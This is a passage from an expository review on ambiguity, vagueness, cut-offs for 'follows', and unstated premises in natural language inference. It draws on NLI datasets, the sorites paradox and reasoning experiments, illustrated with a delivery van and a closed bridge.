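Under this scheme, the "cannot" in the van proof is lexically ambiguous. If it means "is not allowed to", the conclusion of step 2 follows unless there is an exemption. If it means "is unable to", the label is neutral, because a bridge closed by a sign may still be strong enough for four tonnes. "Cannot" also passes the test for ambiguity, because a driver could sensibly say "We can't cross, but of course we can". Many semanticists would say that "cannot" has one meaning, roughly "is not compatible with", and that the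 context supplies either the rules or the physical facts. Whether it has one meaning or two, the prover has to rewrite the sentence.

This ambiguity can make a proof fail even though each step seems fine by itself. Suppose the prover adds the premise that a witness saw the van on the far side of the river, and concludes in step 3 that the van took another road. Step 2 supports only "is not allowed to cross", but step 3 requires "is unable to cross". A checker who reads each step separately and charitably would accept both, although the driver may have ignored the sign. Logicians call this mistake *equivocation*.

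### The same event and the same person

Reference matters most for contradiction, because two sentences can conflict only if they describe the same thing. "A woman is walking" entails "A woman is moving" without any assumption about which women they are, since

∃x(woman(x) ∧ walking(x)) entails ∃x(woman(x) ∧ moving(x)),

where ∃x means "there is at least one x such that". But "A woman is walking" doesn't contradict "A woman is not walking" unless both sentences are about the same woman at the same time. This is why the instructions for SNLI tied both sentences to one photograph.

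SICK, an earlier dataset of 9,927 pairs made from picture captions, had no such instruction. Five online workers judged each pair in both directions. Contradiction should be symmetric, but Kalouli and colleagues found that many pairs had been judged contradictions in one direction only. They attribute most of these cases to the lack of a rule for interpreting the word "a". When correcting the dataset, they therefore adopted the rule that both sentences describe the same events and people, whatever articles they use.

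The rule doesn't specify which parts of the sentences must match. For "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking", Kalouli and colleagues assumed that both sentences describe the same walk and chose contradiction. For "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing", they assumed that both describe the same woman and chose neutral, because a person can walk while dancing. "The man is fasting" and "The man is eating" count as a contradiction because the two are very unlikely to happen at once. Annotators therefore have to judge how unlikely a combination must be to count as a contradiction.

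They also had a rule to choose the sense of an ambiguous word that makes the two sentences describe the same thing. Under this rule, the folded sheet is paper and the pair is an entailment. They later stopped assigning a single label because it hid real alternatives. Their revised scheme allows all three labels for this pair: neutral for a strict reader who doesn't know which kind of sheet it is, entailment if it is paper, and contradiction if it is bed linen.

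Reference also matters for entailment in proofs, because a step usually combines several premises. "The manager approved the plan" and "The manager has resigned" together imply that whoever approved the plan has resigned, but only if both sentences are about the same manager. EntailmentBank's premises are mostly general facts about things like mirrors and light, so the problem presumably comes up less often there than in proofs about particular people and events.

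Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, follow Jiang and de Marneffe in attributing disagreements about reference and time to gaps in the instructions. A clearer rule makes sense for a dataset, where the aim is consistent labels, but it could hide errors in a proof. If the rule tells checkers to assume that both sentences in a step are about the same manager, they will all accept the step, even if there were two managers and only one has resigned.

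### The AmbiEnt dataset

To study ambiguity directly, Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English sentence pairs. They wrote or selected 142 of these themselves. For the rest, they had a language model write pairs similar to ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, then kept those for which a classifier's prediction was at least slightly uncertain. Two linguistics students separately gave each generated pair every label that fit a plausible reading. When a pair had more than one label, the students rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each label. One of the researchers then merged the two students' answers.

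About 35% of the pairs have more than one label. In a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs, the four kinds above make up about 39% of the ambiguities. Another 45% are pragmatic, meaning they depend on what a speaker would normally convey. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Even experts looking for second readings didn't always agree on whether there was one. When four of the researchers labeled the same 50 pairs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on whether entailment applied, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral.

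Liu and colleagues then tested whether ambiguity explains why annotators disagree. For each ambiguous pair, nine online workers chose one label each, as in SNLI, and agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. The workers then saw the ambiguous sentence by itself and marked which of three interpretations were possible. These were usually the two correct rewrites and a distractor made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Finally, they labeled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the ambiguous sentence, and kappa rose to 0.67. For the pair about seminars, seven workers had first chosen entailment and two had not. After rewriting, all nine chose entailment for one version and neutral for the other.

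Some increase in agreement was inevitable because the linguists wrote each rewrite to fit a particular label. But the increase was large, which shows that many of the original disagreements came from people reading the sentence differently. The final kappa is close to SNLI's 0.70, so rewriting seems to turn very contentious pairs into ordinary ones, which still produce some disagreement.

The language models of 2023 did much worse than people. GPT-4 was given four worked examples and asked to write and label the interpretations of a new sentence pair. Online workers judged its answers correct on 32% of 50 pairs, compared with 89.7% for the dataset's own rewrites. GPT-4's answers were also contradictory for 76% of the pairs of interpretations, affirming that the sentence could mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

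### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how far models have improved on GPT-4's 32%. For *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) made 1,529 sentences by changing words in 40 ambiguous ones. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is still ambiguous if "telescope" becomes "binoculars", but not if it becomes "book", because people don't use books to see. Four small, openly available models classified each sentence as ambiguous or not. On the sentences with syntactic ambiguity, their accuracy was between 36% and 53%. The most accurate model scored highest mainly because it classified almost every sentence as ambiguous.

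The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). The probes distinguished ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones with about 90% accuracy, so the models appeared to contain information about ambiguity that they didn't use in their answers. But all 142 sentences in this test were variations on the one about the telescope. A probe could do well by learning which nouns name things that people look through, without detecting ambiguity in general.

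Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested more varied sentences. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences and for the rewrites. Adding this difference to the activations made models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially when it was. But the effect was weak and may partly be a general tendency to say "ambiguous". In one example, a model with the added difference called a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born slightly ambiguous, although "current" specifies which one.

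Whether a model detects an ambiguity also depends on its task. Shore and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and sentences in which one person was much likelier. The models could identify the likelier person or detect ambiguity, but they couldn't do both well at the same time. Given the same instructions as people, GPT-4o became only slightly more likely to answer "mostly ambiguous" on the ambiguous sentences, and Llama 3.1's answers did not change, whereas people's answers changed markedly.

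Newer models have a similar problem when they aren't told to look for ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked about it, but rarely ask the user what they meant. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. The models tended to answer right away and often assumed the wrong reading.

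Models do much better when they are told what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and had models pick exactly three types from a list. About 88% of GPT-5.1's answers were correct, and 92% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. This test is much easier than what a checker's assistant would face, because a real proof doesn't come with a count of its ambiguities.

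The way researchers question models also affects the results. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many models favored one answer, such as "yes", when they had to reply without reasoning first. One-word answers can therefore make models look worse than they are, which may have affected the results in *Trick or Neat*. But detecting ambiguity in Chinese remained hard even for models that could reason at length.

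### Words like "not" and "most"

Scope ambiguity needs logical words, so such words might cause much of the disagreement about entailment. Choi tested this in 2026 on the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. A program searched the sentences for negations, quantifiers (such as "every" and "few") and words that affect *monotonicity*, which is about whether a sentence stays true when a word in it is replaced with a more general or more specific one. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark. If no dogs bark, then no puppies bark, but it doesn't follow that no animals bark. If most dogs bark, it doesn't follow that most animals bark or that most puppies bark.

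The program found words that reverse or block the usual inference in 555 hypotheses, and disagreement was somewhat higher on these. A random hypothesis from the 555 has higher entropy than a random one from the remaining 2,558 about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. But the difference hardly helps to predict disagreement on a particular pair. Depending on the method, the logical features explained between 3.3% and 5% of the variation in entropy. Given one high-entropy pair and one low-entropy pair, a classifier using these features would correctly identify which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the most divisive hypotheses in Choi's examples, "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", contains none of the words the program looked for.

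ChaosNLI contains only pairs that were already disputed, so these figures cover a narrower range of disagreement than ordinary data would. Choi was also the only person who checked the program's output, and checked only 300 hypotheses and no premises. About one in nine of the hypotheses that the program flagged contained no relevant word. In one case, it treated "little" in "little children" as meaning "not much". If such mistakes were concentrated in the most disputed pairs, the difference between the groups could be negligible.

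The program also looked for logical words but didn't check whether a sentence had two scope readings. Hypotheses that combined logical words of different types, as in "not many", had the largest estimated increase in disagreement, but there were only 28 of them, too few for a reliable test. Choi's results therefore suggest that logical words alone explain little disagreement, but they don't show how much scope ambiguity causes.

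### Rewriting a step once per reading

Jayaweera and Dorr propose that a program should detect an ambiguity, identify its kind, rewrite the sentence once for each reading, and then judge each version. In step 2 of the van proof, the checker would judge "The van is not allowed to cross" and "The van is unable to cross" as separate conclusions, and could accept one and reject the other. AmbiEnt gives good evidence that rewriting settles many disagreements. Rewriting also exposes equivocation, because a conclusion about what is allowed can no longer be used as a premise about what is possible.

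Ambiguity multiplies the number of versions to judge. If a step has two premises and a conclusion, and each has two readings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Listing every reading that grammar allows would be impractical. Liu and colleagues cite a study of one collection of sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses when all scope readings were counted. A checker needs to consider only the plausible readings that would change the verdict.

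Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to list such readings, with an answer for each. When a question was ambiguous, they rewarded the model for *recall*, the share of the valid answers that it found, so the reward for finding two of three valid answers was 2/3. When a question had one meaning, they rewarded *precision*, the share of the model's answers that were valid, so the reward for giving the valid answer and a wrong one was 1/2. The trained model covered more valid answers than the methods they compared it with. They limited the model to five readings and suggest asking the user when there are more.

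A prover can avoid much of this extra work because it writes most of the sentences in its own proof, so it can choose one reading of "cannot" and write only that version. It needs several versions mainly when the ambiguous sentence comes from elsewhere, such as a law, a witness or the person who asked the question. If the bakery asks whether its van "can" use the bridge, the prover has to find out which sense the bakery means or answer for both.

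The bigger weakness is that someone has to notice the second reading. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, workers accepted 96.7% of the correct interpretations, but they were shown those interpretations. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people talking while they carried out a task together rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They usually acted on one reading, which sometimes caused confusion later.

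If every checker happens to choose the same reading of an ambiguous step, their verdicts will agree and won't reveal the ambiguity, even if the step fails on another reading. Seven of the nine workers chose entailment for the original pair about seminars. If 7/9 is the true share of people who would choose entailment, a panel of five would choose it unanimously with probability (7/9)⁵, or about 28%.

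Showing checkers a list of readings has a drawback too, as they may accept a reading that a sentence doesn't have simply because someone has suggested it. Liu and colleagues' workers also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, though some of these were probably faithful paraphrases, since translating a sentence into another language and back may barely change it.

Software could flag possibly ambiguous sentences for people to check. Liu and colleagues tried this on 200 political claims. They had a language model paraphrase each claim five times, and flagged the claim if a classifier gave any paraphrase more than one label. One claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before they can get parole, which could mean that the time is among the shortest or among the longest. The method flagged 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous,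 but only about one in eight of the claims it flagged were among these. Some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. Even so, checkers who get many false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

Rewriting doesn't help with step 1 at all, because "heavy" has no second reading there to write out.

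## Vague words and the point at which support is enough

A forty-tonne lorry is clearly a heavy vehicle and a one-tonne hatchback clearly isn't, but competent speakers hesitate or disagree over a range of weights in between, even when they know a vehicle's weight to the kilogram. If that range runs from two tonnes to seven, the bakery's four-tonne van is a *borderline case*, which is why step 1 of the proof is hard to judge.

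Some of the hesitation goes away once people agree on what to compare the van with. Jiang and de Marneffe explain that in the stadium example, forty thousand is a lot of people to have in one place but may not be a lot for a stadium, especially one the speaker finds too small. "Many for a stadium" or "heavy for a delivery vehicle" would specify the comparison, but some numbers and weights would still have no clear answer.

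### The sorites argument

A word without a sharp limit gives rise to a paradox called the *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap. Tradition credits the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides with the original version, which removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that such an argument needs a finite series of values on the scale that decides whether the word applies. For "heavy", weights in kilograms will do:

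- Premise 1: A vehicle that weighs 40,000 kg is heavy.
- Premise 2: If a vehicle that weighs 40,000 kg is heavy, so is one that weighs 39,999 kg.
- Premise 3: If a vehicle that weighs 39,999 kg is heavy, so is one that weighs 39,998 kg.
- The premises continue in this way, one for each kilogram, down to premise 39,991: If a vehicle that weighs 11 kg is heavy, so is one that weighs 10 kg.
- Conclusion: A vehicle that weighs 10 kg is heavy.

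The argument uses only one rule, that A and "if A, then B" give B. Every premise seems true, because removing one kilogram can't stop a heavy vehicle from being heavy. But a bicycle weighs about 10 kg, so the conclusion is absurd. A proof in ordinary language could go wrong in the same way. Most checkers would accept the step from "A 4,000 kg vehicle is heavy" to "A 3,999 kg vehicle is heavy", and a long enough chain of such steps leads to the conclusion that a bicycle is heavy.

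### Three accounts of a borderline case

Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails, and their answers imply different verdicts on step 1.

Timothy Williamson holds that "heavy" has an exact limit, perhaps 4,312 kg, which nobody can discover. On this view, called *epistemicism*, one of the "if" premises is false, but we can't find out which. Step 1 is therefore either right or wrong. Neutral can't be the correct label, because the premise gives the exact weight. If the limit is four tonnes or less, that weight guarantees that the van is heavy, and if the limit is higher, it guarantees that the van isn't. A checker can't know which, so she should answer "I can't tell" and not accept the step. When two checkers disagree, one of them is mistaken, though neither can prove it. Critics usually object that speakers never chose a limit, so it's hard to see what could have set it at 4,312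 kg. Williamson replies that the way people use the word sets it, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace.

On Kit Fine's account, *supervaluation*, every limit from two to seven tonnes is an acceptable way to make "heavy" precise. A sentence is true if it is true for all these limits, false if it is false for all of them, and otherwise neither. "The van is heavy" is true if the limit is three tonnes and false if it is five, so it is neither true nor false. The checker should reject step 1, because its premise is true and its conclusion isn't, but she shouldn't claim that the van is *not* heavy. Whatever limit one picks, exactly one "if" premise of the sorites is false, so it is false that all of them are true, although no particular one is false. Many people find this last result hard to accept.

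Supervaluation also shows that a vague word needn't make a step invalid. "If the van is heavy, a five-tonne van is heavy" is true wherever the limit for "heavy" is set. The vagueness of "heavy" doesn't invalidate step 2 either, as long as the same limit applies to the bridge's closure and to the van.

The third account gives sentences *degrees of truth* between 0 and 1. If the degree to which a vehicle is heavy rises evenly from 0 at two tonnes to 1 at seven, the van's degree is

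(4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.4.

Under one common rule, "if A, then B" falls short of full truth only by the amount that B is less true than A. Removing one kilogram lowers the degree of truth of "The van is heavy" by at most 0.0002, so every "if" premise is at least 0.9998 true. Over the 5,000 kilograms between seven tonnes and two, these small losses add up to 1, and the conclusion is completely false. On this account, the checker should record 0.4. If the form allows only "follows" or "doesn't follow", she also needs a rule for how much truth is enough. Critics object that 0.4 is far too exact for a vague word. The usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, so "The van is heavy and the van is not heavy" also gets 0.4, although it sounds simply false.

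All three accounts support accepting step 1 outright only if the proof adds the premise that sets the limit at three and a half tonnes, since the conclusion then follows whatever "heavy" means elsewhere. Checkers may also disagree about whether a step is borderline, because the ends of the range, at two and seven tonnes, are no more precise than the limit itself.

### Strength and cut-offs

"Follows" is vague in much the same way as "heavy". Suppose John holds one ticket in a raffle with a single prize. Almost nobody would say that "John lost" follows if there are two tickets, but many people would if there are a million. There seems to be no particular number of tickets in between at which it starts to follow. The typical-reader standard requires the hypothesis to be "most likely true", which doesn't specify an exact probability.

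A simple model separates how strong a step is from how strong a person requires it to be. Each step has a strength s, from 0 to 1. Each person has a cut-off t and says "follows" when s is at least t. If people's cut-offs are spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, the share who accept a step of strength s in that range is

(s − 0.70) / 0.30.

If John holds three of the raffle's twenty tickets, the strength of "John lost" is 17/20, or 0.85, and half the people accept it. If he holds only one, the strength is 0.95 and five in six accept it. Everyone who can do the calculation agrees on the strength, so they differ only in their cut-offs for accepting the sentence.

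For most steps nobody can calculate the strength. In an example from Kalouli and colleagues, the premise is that a woman is cutting a tomato and the hypothesis is that she is slicing it. The support is good but incomplete, since she may be cutting it into squares, and two people can easily differ about how good it is. Let e be the amount by which a person overestimates the strength, with a negative e for an underestimate. The person then says "follows" when s + e ≥ t, which is the same as

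s ≥ t − e.

Only the difference between t and e affects the verdict. Now compare two groups. In one, everybody sees the true strength and cut-offs are spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00. In the other, everybody has a cut-off of 0.85, but their estimates are spread evenly from 0.15 too low to 0.15 too high, with a fresh error for each judgment. Both groups accept a step at the rate (s − 0.70) / 0.30, whatever its strength, so a dataset that records only how many people chose each label can't distinguish them. It takes several verdicts from the same person:

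| | Cut-offs differ | Estimates of strength differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a step of strength 0.85 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accept a step of strength 0.95 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Accept both of two steps of strength 0.85 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Give the same verdict on a step of strength 0.85 when asked again | always | half the time |

Even repeated verdicts don't show whether a person is lenient or always sees inferences as 0.1 stronger than they are. One could try to measure cut-offs directly with raffles of different sizes, but people may treat raffles as a special case. Many refuse to infer that John lost even when the odds against him are a million to one, yet would still accept the inference about the tomato.

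In step 1, the checkers probably differ mainly in perceived strength. A checker who draws the line for "heavy" at three and a half tonnes thinks the van's weight proves that it is heavy, and one who draws it at five tonnes thinks the weight proves that it isn't, so their cut-offs for "follows" make no difference.

### Changing the question

Psychologists use a similar model, *signal detection theory*, long used in research on perception. According to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, a person's cut-off can move with the task's demands or personal preference while the ability to tell strong items from weak ones stays the same. If so, asking whether a conclusion "necessarily" follows, rather than whether it is "plausible", should raise the cut-off and change nothing else.

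In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), Lance Rips had one group judge whether arguments were deductively correct and another judge whether the same arguments were inductively strong, to test whether the two judgments differ only in their cut-off on a single scale of support. One argument went from "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets clean" to "Jill rolls in the mud", which is valid, though the premise is odd. Another went from "Jill rolls in the mud" to "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets dirty", which is invalid but likely. The first group favored arguments of the valid kind, and the second favored those of the likely kind. Different cut-offs on one scale can't explain this reversal, because any cut-off that lets in the weaker of two arguments also lets in the stronger.

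But the people who judged strength may have used their own knowledge about mud, which would give the arguments different strengths in the two groups. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, therefore used arguments with the content removed, such as one from "Jill does D and Jill does R" to "Jill does D". Forty students judged whether the premise "necessarily" made the conclusion true, and another forty judged whether it made the conclusion "plausible". A second experiment, with 96 people, used arguments about categories, such as "All birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C" and the invalid reverse.

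| Experiment | Question | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | necessarily true | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| Letters | plausible | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Categories | necessarily true | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Categories | plausible | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |

The last column measures how well people separate valid from invalid arguments:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

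where H and F are the shares of valid and invalid arguments that a person accepts, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The table gives the average over participants. If the wording only moved the cut-off, d′ would stay the same, and it didn't.

In the first experiment, the group that judged plausibility accepted 93% of the valid arguments and 55% of the invalid ones. If the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form equally wide bell curves, raising this group's cut-off until it accepts only 22% of the invalid arguments should lower its acceptance of valid ones to about 72%. The other group accepted 89% of the valid arguments. The mismatch may be smaller than this, because the students' confidence ratings suggest that the strengths of the valid arguments were more spread out. With the ratio of spreads that Heit and Rotello estimated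 for the plausibility group, the same calculation gives about 83%. Each student also judged only four valid and four invalid arguments, so individual acceptance rates are very coarse, as *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* notes.

Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, report that later experiments by Heit and Rotello, up to 2010, also found a higher d′ for "necessarily" across many kinds of argument. They doubt that this requires two kinds of reasoning. In their own experiment, 485 online participants saw arguments whose conclusions differed in one word, such as "it is necessary (or plausible) that horses have enzyme X". Each person saw several such words. With "necessary", participants accepted 82% of valid arguments and 41% of invalid ones. With "plausible", they accepted 94% of valid arguments and 82% of invalid ones.

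Lassiter and Goodman explain the pattern with a single scale of probability and an exponent for each word:

P(it is M that C) = P(C)^α,

where C is the conclusion, P(C) is its probability given the premises, and M is the word. Compared with a conclusion that has no such word, their estimated exponent was 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible". If people accept the plain conclusion 70% of the time, they should accept it about 61% of the time with "necessary" (0.7 to the power 1.38) and 92% with "plausible", leaving out the small share of random answers that the model also allows. If they accept the plain conclusion 95% of the time, the predictions are 93% and 99%. The wording therefore matters most for steps of middling strength, and d′ changes with it even though there is only one scale.

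Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested a large set of models against three collections of data. The only testable model that fitted all three had one dimension of argument strength and separate cut-offs for the two kinds of question. The evidence therefore supports the idea that instructions move cut-offs, but Heit and Rotello's results don't fit the simplest version, in which only the cut-off changes.

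The word "necessarily" also didn't get people to apply the strict standard. People accepted invalid arguments as necessary in more than a fifth of their answers in Heit and Rotello's experiments, and in two-fifths in Lassiter and Goodman's experiment, which used more realistic properties.

### Whether people keep the same cut-off

Instructions can also bring annotators' standards closer together, but only so far. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 sentence pairs to nine graduate students in three groups. One group had SNLI's instructions, one had more detailed ones, and one had only the definitions of the labels. The researchers expected half the pairs to be controversial. In one of these, the premise is that a man is holding a small animal in one hand and the hypothesis is that he is holding a big one, and people may differ about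 which animals are small.

| Instructions | Agreement, clear pairs | Agreement, controversial pairs | Average difficulty rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72.1 | 51.9 | 2.14 |
| More detailed | 76.7 | 52.5 | 1.95 |
| Definitions only | 50.8 | 38.9 | 1.50 |

The extra detail hardly helped with the controversial pairs. The students who had only definitions agreed least and found the task easiest, perhaps because nothing prompted them to think about how much support is enough. Each group had only three students, so some of these differences may be due to who was in which group.

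There is less evidence that individuals keep the same cut-off over time. Heit and Rotello's participants judged each argument only once, so the results don't show whether their verdicts would have stayed the same. VariErr's annotators accepted nearly nine in ten of their own reasons when they reread them, even though earlier annotators had disagreed about the sentence pairs. If most of that disagreement came from estimates that change from day to day, VariErr's annotators would probably have rejected more of their own reasons. But people may find their own reasons persuasive when they see them again, and so appear more consistent than they would if they labeled the pairs afresh.

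Chew and colleagues found that some of these four annotators were stricter than others. This finding fits stable personal cut-offs, but it fits equally well if some of the four regularly saw other people's reasons as weaker than the rest did.

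## Unstated background knowledge in an inference

Two checkers who read a step the same way and are equally strict can still reach different verdicts if one supplies a fact that the step leaves out and the other doesn't. Such a fact is an *unstated premise*, and an argument that relies on one is an *enthymeme*. In an example that Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues repeat, someone says that Walnut Street is shorter and concludes "We should take Walnut Street". The conclusion depends on a rule such as "If a route is the shortest, we should take it". Few people would state this rule, and it is false whenever the shortest route is blocked.

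Almost every everyday inference has a gap of this kind. "Tom is tall and thin" gives "Tom is tall" without help, but getting from dogs in a field to animals in a field already takes the premise that dogs are animals. Step 2 of the van proof goes from the bridge's closure to heavy vehicles, and the van's being one, to "The van cannot cross the old bridge". Even if "cannot" means only "is not allowed to", the step needs at least these premises:

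| Unstated premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| If a bridge is closed to certain vehicles, they are not allowed to cross it | Word meaning |
| A closure applies to local firms as well as to strangers | General world knowledge |
| The closure order counts as heavy whatever step 1 counts as heavy | Specialist knowledge |
| The bakery has no exemption | Assumption about the situation |
| The closure will still be in force when the van arrives | Assumption about the situation |

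Any competent speaker knows what "closed" means, and nearly any adult knows roughly how road closures work. Knowing what "heavy" covers in a closure order requires knowledge of traffic law. The last two premises concern only this bakery and this bridge, so general education doesn't teach them, and a checker has to find them out or assume them.

### Where word meaning ends

Philosophers call a sentence *analytic* if its meaning alone makes it true, like "No bachelor is married", and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on how the world is. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that nobody had explained this difference. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns the example into a truth of logic, but only if the two expressions mean the same thing. A dictionary entry is only a record that they do, and the other explanations of sameness of meaning that Quine considered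 relied on analytic truth, which was what needed explaining. He also thought that people test their beliefs as a whole against experience, so they could give up any one of them, even an apparent definition, if they changed enough of the others. Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people largely agree on how to classify new examples, which would be odd if there were no difference. For example, we would disbelieve someone who said that a three-year-old understands an advanced theory in logic, but we wouldn't understand what someone meant by saying that a three-year-old is an adult.

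Even if Grice and Strawson are right about the clear cases, many premises in ordinary texts are unclear. One problem from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges pairs the premise that Philip Morris "makes Marlboro, the world's best-selling cigarette" with the hypothesis that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. The missing premise is that making a product involves owning its brand. This may be part of what "makes" means when a newspaper applies it to a company, or a fact about the tobacco business.

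Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*, conclude that the distinction linguists make between what the language itself supports and what facts about the world support is too hard to draw. They instead ask people to report any missing premise, whatever its kind. When they sorted some of the premises they had collected, they put 15 under word meaning (such as that buying entails selling), 9 under finer points of language and 13 under world knowledge. In this sample, missing premises about language were more common than missing premises about the world.

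### How many inferences have gaps

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis drew 150 problems at random from the third of these challenges, held in 2007. The organisers had labeled all 150 as entailments. Three experts in logic or linguistics judged each problem again, watching for missing premises. An expert who accepted the entailment could write down any premise it needed, and one who rejected it could explain why. The two researchers then merged the answers into one verdict per problem:

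| Verdict | Experts' judgments | Problems after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Follows as it stands | 223 (50%) | 44 (29%) |
| Follows with added premises | 146 (33%) | 64 (43%) |
| Doesn't follow | 80 (18%) | 42 (28%) |

The right-hand column is harsher because the researchers often sided with a single expert who had found a gap that the other two missed. These decisions were the researchers' own judgments, but they suggest that even experts told to look for missing premises supply many of them without noticing.

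The experts agreed poorly on whether a problem was an entailment (Fleiss' kappa 0.21). All three found the same gap in the Marlboro problem, but two answered yes, provided that making something involves owning it, and the third answered no, on the grounds that it doesn't. Kappa rose to 0.33 when the researchers counted both "yes, with an added premise" and "no" as doubtful. All three experts agreed on whether a problem was doubtful in 48% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had doubted half the problems at random.

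In 12 of the 42 problems that failed outright, the organisers had treated a claim as a fact. In one, they concluded that mental health problems among the young are increasing because the British Medical Association had warned that they were. In eight others they had confused an intention or a permission with an event. For example, one premise is that the footballer Ray Wilkins was allowed to leave Milan in 1987, and the hypothesis is that he left. In another six they had treated the past as the present. But some of these are faults only by a strict standard. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), annotators in the first challenge were instructed to ignore tense and to accept inferences that were very probable. Under those rules, an annotator could well accept that Wilkins left.

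*Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (LoBue and Yates, 2011) makes it easier to see what people supply. From the 600 pairs of the fifth challenge, LoBue and Yates picked 108 that grammar, synonyms and similar linguistic knowledge could not settle. One of the two researchers then spent more than three months writing a short proof for each pair, and the proofs used 221 statements about the world, about two per pair. In one pair, a woman who gave birth to octuplets has four of them at home "along with her six other children", and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The paper's condensed proof adds that octuplets are eight children and that 8 + 6 = 14. It also needs the unstated premise that the four babies who aren't at home are alive.

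They sorted the statements into 20 kinds, and five undergraduates then did the same independently. Six of the kinds were:

| Kind | Example | Share of statements | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Functionality | A person can have only one father | 8.7% | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter connected with a painting most likely painted it | 3.8% | 0.15 |
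| Omniscience | The text mentions every charge against the accused | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| Cultural or situational | A half-hour drive is "near" | 2.1% | 0.27 |

*Omniscience* is the assumption that a text contains everything relevant to its story. In one example, the premise is that a man pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis that he is accused of robbery is labeled "contradiction". This label is correct only if he faced no other charges. Checkers who assume omniscience will take the unmentioned robbery charge to be ruled out, and those who don't will choose neutral. An annotator who presumes that the bakery has no exemption because the proof doesn't mention one is also assuming omniscience.

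The twenty kinds covered 97% of the statements, and overall kappa was 0.68. Kappa here measures how well students agreed on what kind of knowledge a statement was, not on whether the inference needed it. LoBue and Yates note that another proof of the same pair might use different knowledge. They also meant their statements to be usually true rather than always true, and some are shaky. One proof concludes that Putin supports Medvedev because Putin supports a party that supports Medvedev, on the ground that support is transitive. Adding such a rule makes the proof formally complete, but a checker still has to decide whether a rule that is usually true is enough.

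Unstated background knowledge doesn't always cause disagreement. Six experts labeled a sample of the dataset that Havaldar and colleagues built, with three experts judging each pair. At least two of the three agreed with the dataset's label on 94% of the implied entailments, which need shared background knowledge, and on 96% of the explicit ones. The dataset's premises describe short, ordinary scenes, so the background was mostly knowledge that everyone has.

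### Attempts to write the missing premises

Arguments about public questions are harder, because a missing premise can be what people disagree about. Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019), in *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, had two trained annotators read 719 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts and add the fewest and simplest sentences that would make the connection between the two explicit. A third expert combined the two annotators' versions. One writer argued that capital punishment is not a solution because courts may make mistakes. The added sentences were that courts decide about capital punishment and that "Mistakes don't lead to solutions". About 84% of the added sentences were general statements about kinds of things, compared with 64% of the original text. Becker and colleagues note that people's intuitions differ about what is missing. They compared the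 two annotators' versions by similarity of wording, which can't show whether both found the same gap.

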